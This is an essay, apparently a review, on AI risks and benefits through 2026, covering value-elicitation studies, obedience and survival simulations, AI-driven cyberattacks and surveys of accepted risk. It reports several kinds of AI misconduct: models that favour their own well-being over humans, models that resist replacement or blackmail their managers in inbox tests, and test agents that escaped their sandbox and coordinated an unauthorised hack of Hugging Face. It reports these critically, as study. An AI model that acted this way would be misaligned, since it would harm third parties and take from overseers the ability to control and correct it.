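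In a second result, the same model made the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, even on the weakened version. The model took about a week to devise it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. An attacker with a practical method can skip most of that checking by trying it on a real target. A defender who receives hundreds of reports has to work out which ones are correct and then repair the affected systems. The more flaws AI finds, the greater this disadvantage becomes for defenders, unless AI also gets better at checking and repairing.

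### What models say about lives

The simplest way to investigate whether a capable AI would choose to hurt people is to ask it. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. It includes statements that harming innocent people can be right if it saves more people overall. People's agreement with these statements averages 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 11 models that answered consistently, nine agreed significantly less than people do. GPT-4, for example, averaged 2.04.

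These models are now old, and a questionnaire gives only a rough picture. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a more searching method. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked 23 models, over and over, which of two they preferred. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), choosing the numbers that best predicted the answers through the formula

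P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the formula predicts that the model will pick each option half the time. If *x*'s average is one unit higher and the square root is also one, it predicts that the model will pick *x* 84% of the time. The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller ones', and the largest models rarely had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

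To compare the value of different lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives of each kind:

U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

The 2025 paper "Utility Engineering" estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

These alarming exchange rates are easy to misread, because a rate of ten to one can come from a strong preference for one nationality or from a weak preference in a model whose utilities rise little with the number of lives. Suppose Japan and the United States have the same *a*, and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life is worth e^0.23, or about 1.26, American lives. If *a* is 0.1, it is worth about ten. Low sensitivity to the number of lives would also be a serious fault. On a logarithmic curve, going from a million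 lives to a billion adds no more utility than going from one life to a thousand.

Other findings concern misalignment. The more capable the models were, the more strongly they chose against gaining power by coercion and against futures in which their own preferences had changed. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would predict the second finding. Mazeika and colleagues stress that it does not show that present models resist such changes.

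### Do the answers hold up?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, but put some of the questions inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. The rankings of world events such as nuclear war, mass extinction and a cure for Alzheimer's disease were especially stable.

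Finer judgements about human lives changed much more between settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing the death of one person for six of seven world regions, compared with none in the neutral setting. A model's exchange rate between lives may therefore depend as much on the kind of text it is producing as on any lasting value.

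Even a stable preference might have no effect on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models consistently ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people from particular countries. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which cause each text was written for preferred the one for the higher-ranked cause 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

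The models could do better when simply encouraged to try hard, and the texts they wrote that way won 76.8% of comparisons. When the prize would fund something clearly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no cause attached. So the models responded to an obviously bad purpose, even though their detailed rankings of lives made no measurable difference to their effort. This makes GPT-4o's exchange rates less worrying as a guide to how it would act, although writing a better essay is very different from deciding whom to rescue.

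None of these studies reports what a model would do if it could end all suffering only by ending humanity. Most models would probably say no, since they reject much smaller sacrifices in the questionnaire. But Metzinger's superintelligence reaches its conclusion through long reasoning about what is good for people, and a quick choice between A and B does not test where such reasoning would lead.

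### Choices under pressure

Some researchers test models in simulations where harming people serves a goal. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) had 11 models play agents that needed resources to survive. The agents could take what the rules allowed, cooperate, or use a forbidden resource that humans depended on. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others varied with the circumstances. Many models behaved worse when resources were scarce. A feedback system that simulated guilt and satisfaction reduced the violations.

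*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapts a 1960s study by the psychologist Stanley Milgram. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful shocks, and many obeyed to the end. Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran 11 open-source models through eight versions of the situation, 30 times each. Most models reached or approached the maximum shock before refusing, even while expressing distress. A model can apparently object to cruelty and still continue it when an authority insists.

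However, nobody received a shock, and the models may have had enough clues to work that out. Their training text contains many accounts of Milgram's experiment, so some models may have recognised the story and continued it as they had read it. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it takes the scene for fiction, or better if it takes it for a safety test. More realistic scenes help, but more capable models will also be better at spotting their flaws.

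### Training for independence or obedience

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared two opposite ways of trying to shape a model's choices through training. They wrote one set of principles for a "virtuous" agent, based on Aristotle's account of what lets rational beings flourish. This agent values honesty and justice, but also autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence. Another set describes a "subordinate" agent that accepts human authority and the role people give it. A third, generic set requires only that the assistant be helpful and harmless.

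For each set, a model drafted answers to difficult requests, criticised them in the light of the principles and rewrote them. Del Pinal and colleagues then trained models on the rewritten answers and tested them in several ways:

- They asked whether the models would endorse 779 statements about such things as gaining power or avoiding human oversight.
- They had another AI system press the models, over several rounds of conversation, to give up access or authority.
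- They gave the models a staff inbox containing news of a planned change, such as their own replacement, and recorded whether they acted against it.
- They measured how readily the models helped with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and other ordinary misuse.

The virtuous models were the most inclined to seek power and resist control, and the subordinate models were the least inclined. The subordinate models were the easiest to misuse and the virtuous ones the hardest, because a model trained to defer to people also deferred to people with bad intentions. The pattern appeared in both small and larger models, and in their actions as well as their statements.

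The title is stronger than the experiments support. "Existential risk" here means a set of attitudes that could be dangerous in a much more powerful system, and some of them, such as a wish to be more creative, sound harmless. In the inbox test, models counted as acting against the decision whether they blackmailed their managers or only asked them to reconsider. The models trained on the virtuous principles scored high on wanting autonomy, as expected, because those principles also called for it.

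The results for the generic models also weaken the supposed dilemma. These models resisted misuse about as well as the virtuous ones and were less inclined to seek power, so a developer who cared only about human safety would have no reason to choose the virtuous training. Del Pinal and colleagues consider it for the sake of the AI's own well-being, if it has any. The harder choice is between the generic and the subordinate models, since the more obedient models resisted human control less but were easier to misuse.

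Nobody knows whether these differences would persist in a superintelligence. The smallest models in the study have seven billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems, and could not resist a real attempt to shut them down. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that a virtuous superintelligence might choose to let people flourish, but people would then depend on it continuing to do so.

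## What deployed AI has solved and damaged so far

Experiments cannot show what happens when millions of people use AI for their own purposes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so by December 2026 there were about four years of widespread use to examine.

### Proofs in days, medicines in years

AI's clearest successes are in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version existed a day later. OpenAI (2026) published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of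 a large table of numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

None of these results treats a disease, raises anyone's income or prevents a war. The result about the permanent could hardly do so directly, because it proves that a shortcut does not exist. Pure mathematics sometimes becomes useful much later, as number theory did in modern encryption, but nobody knows which of these proofs will.

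Progress in medicine has been slower. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, kills many patients within three to five years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a drug target and design the drug, rentosertib. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air in one breath than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 people.

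On 9 September 2026 Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. But ziritaxestat, another drug for the same disease, also looked promising in a 12-week trial and then failed in Phase 3.

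Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug. Human testing began in 2021, so if approval comes in 2029 or 2030, testing will have taken eight or nine years. An AI that invented the drug instantly would have shortened the whole process by only about 15%. Better AI might help by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, but researchers would have to watch patients for just as long to find out whether those drugs work.

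### Measured effects on health and income

Some deployed systems already affect patients. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI to help read the scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. This is a real benefit, though finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent deaths, because some tumours would never have caused harm.

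Evidence on income is less encouraging, and it comes from older chatbots. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Many workers said that chatbots saved them time, but the study found an average effect on earnings close to zero and could rule out one larger than about 2%. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave an AI adviser to poorer people, small-business owners in Kenya, and found no average improvement. Owners who were already doing well gained, but struggling owners did worse.

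As for war, armies use AI to help choose targets, and nobody can credit it with having prevented a conflict. (A war that AI had prevented would also be hard to count.)

AI has helped defenders of computer systems more visibly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Statistics don't count the harm these repairs prevent as a benefit of AI. The repairs also show how many flaws attackers could find.

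### The surge in cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers run programs that direct AI agents to search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers originally wrote these programs for security teams to test their own defences.

The NCSC found that the agents exploited only familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agents' advantages were speed, low cost and thoroughness. An agent can find a forgotten key in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the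 intruders a foothold for later use.

Japan has better figures. Its privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times as many per day. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 2,094 reports from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The headline's 260 million is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. The count leaves out breaches at banks and telecommunications companies.

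How much of the surge is due to AI is uncertain. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) reports only that people think AI likely played a role in many of the breaches. Of the 830 breaches in October, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each and four affected more than ten million. The number of reports can exceed the number of attacks, since one intrusion at a shared supplier can expose many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes a single attack in November that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. Still, the timing fits the British evidence, and AI plausibly caused at least part of the increase.

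The American evidence has no such numbers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world. (The FBI calls AI of any kind "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires the term, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).) The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, so its warning shows that the attacks are widespread but not how much damage they did.

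ARTEX, one of the tools the FBI describes, is a clear case of dual use. ThreatRoundup (2026) notes in *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* that attackers were abusing this free security-testing program within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. Researchers who searched the internet for ARTEX control panels up to late November found 8,427, and about 90% of them had first appeared after GitHub removed the program. Although some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, removing a useful attack tool seems to do little once people have copies.

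These attacks count as misuse because people still choose the targets and supervise the work. They also support the earlier argument that institutions slow benefits more than they slow misuse. Criminals took weeks to adopt ARTEX, while patients face a wait of years for rentosertib.

### Agents that left their tests

In other incidents, nobody had told the agents to attack an outside target. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

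The best-documented case is a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to investigate it with a contractor from another research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated the hack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

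According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website that draws on METR's work, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Investigators have records of 1,206 agents connected with the incident, and roughly 700 of those records contain evidence that the agent took part in the attack. At least 20 agents considered whether they should join in this or other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

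The 1,206 records cover agents already linked to the incident, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents in general turn to crime when they get the chance. The agents seem to have been trying to do well on their tests, not to gain power for its own sake. That makes the case more relevant to instrumental convergence, since breaking into a company's computers was a means to an ordinary goal. The break-in was far less drastic than the power-seeking that Thorstad says an argument for catastrophe needs. But it weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's sensible answers, because these agents could raise a moral doubt and then fail to act on it.

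### How severe the harm has been

So far these incidents are mild by the standard of past disasters. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. A breach at Yahoo in 2013 exposed three billion accounts. The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths to the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, whereas the published accounts of the British, Japanese and American attacks include no deaths. The gravest allegations against deployed AI are in lawsuits that several American families have brought against AI companies over the suicides of relatives who had confided in chatbots.

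The benefits and harms of deployed AI have both been far smaller than those debated for superintelligence. AI has not ended a major disease or lifted a country out of poverty, and it has not killed millions of people.

### What four quiet years can show

The NCSC's statements show how quickly a reassuring record can change. In late September there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the surge in newly discovered flaws, and on 3 November officials still had not observed one. Three weeks later the agency announced the marked rise and dated its start to September, so attacks had probably already been increasing for much of the time when the record looked quiet.

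Rare catastrophes are harder still to rule out from experience. Suppose that AI carries the same probability *p* of catastrophe every year. The chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. Statisticians commonly exclude a value of *p* if it would have made the observed record less than 5% likely, so the highest value that survives is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four quiet years therefore exclude only a yearly risk above about 53%, which hardly anyone believes in. Smaller risks would take much longer to exclude:

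| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of four quiet years | Quiet years needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 1% | 96% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | about 3,000 |

The years without a catastrophe are still some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 10% were equally likely should now raise the chance of the lower figure from 50% to about 59%. But that is a small change, given that Jones's planner would make opposite decisions at yearly risks of 1% and 2%.

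Even this calculation gives the record too much weight, because it treats the four years as repeated trials of the same systems, when developers replace their systems every few months with more capable ones. If the systems of 2026 differ so much from earlier ones that only their own year counts, one year without a catastrophe rules out only a risk above 95%. If the danger begins at a level of ability that no system has yet reached, the record provides no evidence about it.

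Extinction poses another difficulty because nobody would survive to record it. Anyone who looks back will find a history without one, however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of low risk. They have less reason to disagree about disasters that leave survivors, so the absence of such disasters is informative, though only within the limits shown in the table.

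The absence of a benefit so far, like the absence of a catastrophe, doesn't show that AI will never produce one. An AI-designed drug that entered human trials in 2022 would probably still be in them, even if it were a cure, so the lack of such cures in 2026 is almost no evidence that AI can't produce them. Proofs of famous conjectures don't show that it can, either, since success in mathematics doesn't depend on how a patient's body responds.

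### How fast the record goes out of date

In 2026 METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how fast AI was improving. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

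Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, a test of Anthropic's best model from October 2025 was out of date a year later by nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

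METR's tentative guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If METR is right, this record of deployed AI's effects could become outdated even faster in 2027.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate concerns tasks with clear answers, and twice the progress on those needn't mean twice the progress on running a clinical trial, or twice the danger.

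Formal safety assessments can go out of date just as quickly. METR examined Anthropic's August assessment of the risks of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

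New drugs would still need years of trials, so faster progress may make the harms visibly worse before the largest benefits appear, even if those benefits eventually outweigh the harms.

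## Surveys of the risk that researchers and the public accept

Four years of deployed AI can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so people who want a number usually ask experts how likely they think one is. Pollsters much less often ask how much risk people would accept.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The most widely quoted figures, which are no longer current, come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

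A minority of high answers can pull a mean well above the median. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, nobody can tell how much of the researchers' median estimate of 5% was for extinction alone.

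The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His objection has some merit, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction and is asked for a percentage may put 5% to mean "unlikely", even if one in a million would be closer to what they believe.

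Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had little more reason than others to volunteer. Grace's best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The overall figure therefore can't have come from a group of especially worried researchers.

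That answers the objection about self-selection, but it also makes the 5% less useful as a forecast, because many respondents had hardly considered the question. Grace treats the figures as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

In other samples, people who know more about the subject do seem more concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

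### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

A larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. They object to asking researchers for probabilities, which they think hides uncertainty and treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. A further 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk.

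The two results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% figure measures priorities, so it doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Someone could hold this view too while believing that AI poses a 5% risk of extinction. For example, Jones's planner with a curvature of 2 would accept that risk if AI also halved mortality.

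Self-selection could be a bigger problem here than in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4.3% of the people they invited, and they did not pay participants. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

### Forecasts from 2026

The newest expert figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The main question defined a catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

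| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might now lead some members to give the rapid scenario more weight.

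The same panel then forecast the benefits of AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Rapid progress would also cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000, and raise annual growth in rich countries to 5%, from about 2% recently. The experts expect life satisfaction to barely change either way.

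These benefits are much smaller than those in the economic models, which assumed 10% growth or lives of 1,400 years. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, raising growth from 2% to 5% justifies an extinction risk of at most 3.2%. If mortality also fell immediately by enough to raise life expectancy from 85 to 95, that limit would be about 8.4%. But the ten-year gap is a forecast for 2100, so the true limit is between 3.2% and 8.4%.

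The experts think rapid progress would add eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, Jones's planner would probably refuse the added risk. If each killed only a tenth of the population, the planner would treat it as equivalent to a 0.8% risk of extinction and accept it easily. The planner's decision therefore depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill beyond the first 10%, which these forecasts don't specify.

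### What researchers would accept

There is less evidence about the risk that researchers would tolerate. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those who answered, 77% prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and 23% chose the reverse.

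This shows that most of them reject the view that general AI should be built whatever the risk, but not how much risk they would accept. The question didn't define "acceptable", so someone who would accept a 20% chance of extinction and someone who would accept one in a million could both have chosen the first answer.

Experts may also weigh the same risks and benefits differently from other people. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public judged various uses of AI. Perceived benefits influenced the experts' overall judgements more than the public's, while perceived risks influenced the public's more. The difference was small, but it fits Jones's suspicion that the people who design AI tolerate more risk than average.

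### Do they disagree about facts or about values?

If optimists and pessimists valued different things, better evidence about AI wouldn't bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why the two groups disagree, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. They used several language models to break each argument into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and judged that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other.

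The contradictions came mostly from forecasts and claims about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects AI assistants to screen out manipulative AI much as filters screen out spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, thinks that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. They agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction is unacceptable.

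Events could in principle settle a disagreement of this kind, though perhaps too late to be useful. But the method may understate differences in values, because speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated and the language models had to infer them. Two people who agree that extinction would be unacceptable may also disagree about whether a 1% chance of it is acceptable, and that disagreement is unlikely to come up in a podcast debate about whether AI will kill everyone.

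### As safe as flying

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 said AI systems should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares this standard with forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too dangerous.

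The article doesn't show the whole calculation, but readers can reconstruct most of it. Noetel counts about 150 deaths a year from commercial flying. Multiplying by 4,000 gives 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI, or about 1,600 a day, which matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. Over the 75 years to 2100, the total is 45 million expected deaths. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that would kill about 27% of the world's population gives the same expected total.

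The image of daily crashes is misleading because these deaths are an average across possible futures. Nobody dies in nearly all of them, but billions die in a few. The AI figure is also less reliable than the aviation figure, because it comes from forecasts of something that has never happened rather than from accident records. Even if the forecasters overestimated the risk a hundredfold, though, AI would still be 40 times as deadly as flying.

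The 94% should not be treated as a considered limit on risk. Flying is a familiar example of a dangerous activity that regulators have made safe, and few people would tell a pollster that they want AI to be less safe than that, especially when the question mentions no trade-off for safety. Taken literally, the standard would allow AI to cause 150 deaths a year, as aviation does, or 11,250 by 2100. A one-in-730,000 chance of human extinction has the same expected number of deaths. Even the most cautious planners in Jones's tables accept risks thousands of times higher.

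### Offering the trade itself

Noetel's survey also offered people a version of the bargain, which is rare. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years alone would justify a 33% risk of extinction. Häggström predicted that ordinary people would reject such gambles, and this result supports him, though it doesn't show how much risk the other half would take.

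About 80% of respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. In Bostrom's basic model, however, delay is the worse choice. Launching now at a 5% risk of extinction gives people alive today an average of 1,330 more years of life, while waiting ten years gives them about 1,090, because 22% of them die before the launch.

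People may prefer to wait because they care about humanity's future, or because they don't expect AI to give them centuries of life. They may also have overlooked the people who would die in the meantime. As Noetel describes it, the question mentioned the reduction in risk but none of the benefits that a delay would postpone. A fairer test of Bostrom's gamble would state both and ask about extinction rather than an unspecified catastrophe.

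Other surveys measure hopes and fears separately. In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) reports that 48% of nearly 52,000 Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. They chose from 17 hopes, so each would have been picked by about 18% of people if the choices were random. Anthropic did not ask how much risk they would accept in exchange for these cures.

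When the company asked in late 2025 what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of respondents put "prioritizing safety over growth" among their top three answers and 27% included slowing down development. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations and had them choose one from each pair. The regulations differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it favoured safety than if it favoured innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United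 States, and in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Asking people directly gives a more lopsided result. In Noetel's survey, 72% of Australians said government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Differences between the countries may explain part of the gap, but people probably also give safety more weight when it is the only thing they are asked to consider.

### How people judge extinction

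People who say they would refuse a 1% risk of extinction may still not see extinction as a special kind of disaster. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the British and American public a version of Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The experimenters then asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third.

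Most people in the British sample said that the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. That is the natural answer for anyone who counts deaths, since the first step kills four times as many people. Only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that the second step was worse. That share rose to about half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the experimenters asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when people learned that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future.

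So people do not firmly reject Parfit's view. They seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future. This also complicates any survey that offers the AI bargain, because describing a wonderful future makes the gamble more attractive but also makes extinction look like a greater loss.

### How the question and the sample change the answer

Changes in wording sometimes matter very little. In April 2023, YouGov used three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for the pause was 57% when the question was plain, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also gave the critics' case.

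In the same poll, more Americans were concerned about human extinction when the question named a cause. 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 46% for AI causing it and 66% for nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear war should be at least as concerned about extinction from any cause, so the specific questions must have prompted some of the concern.

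People mention AI much less often when pollsters ask them to name the likely causes of extinction without offering a list. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a survey in which only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned it. People who believe AI could cause extinction may also not treat it as a priority. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues.

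The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 65% of Australians took that view and the other 35% thought the reverse, with nobody in between. Four months later, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The campaign reported the lower figure even though it wants stricter rules. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the different wording and answer options probably explain most of the gap.

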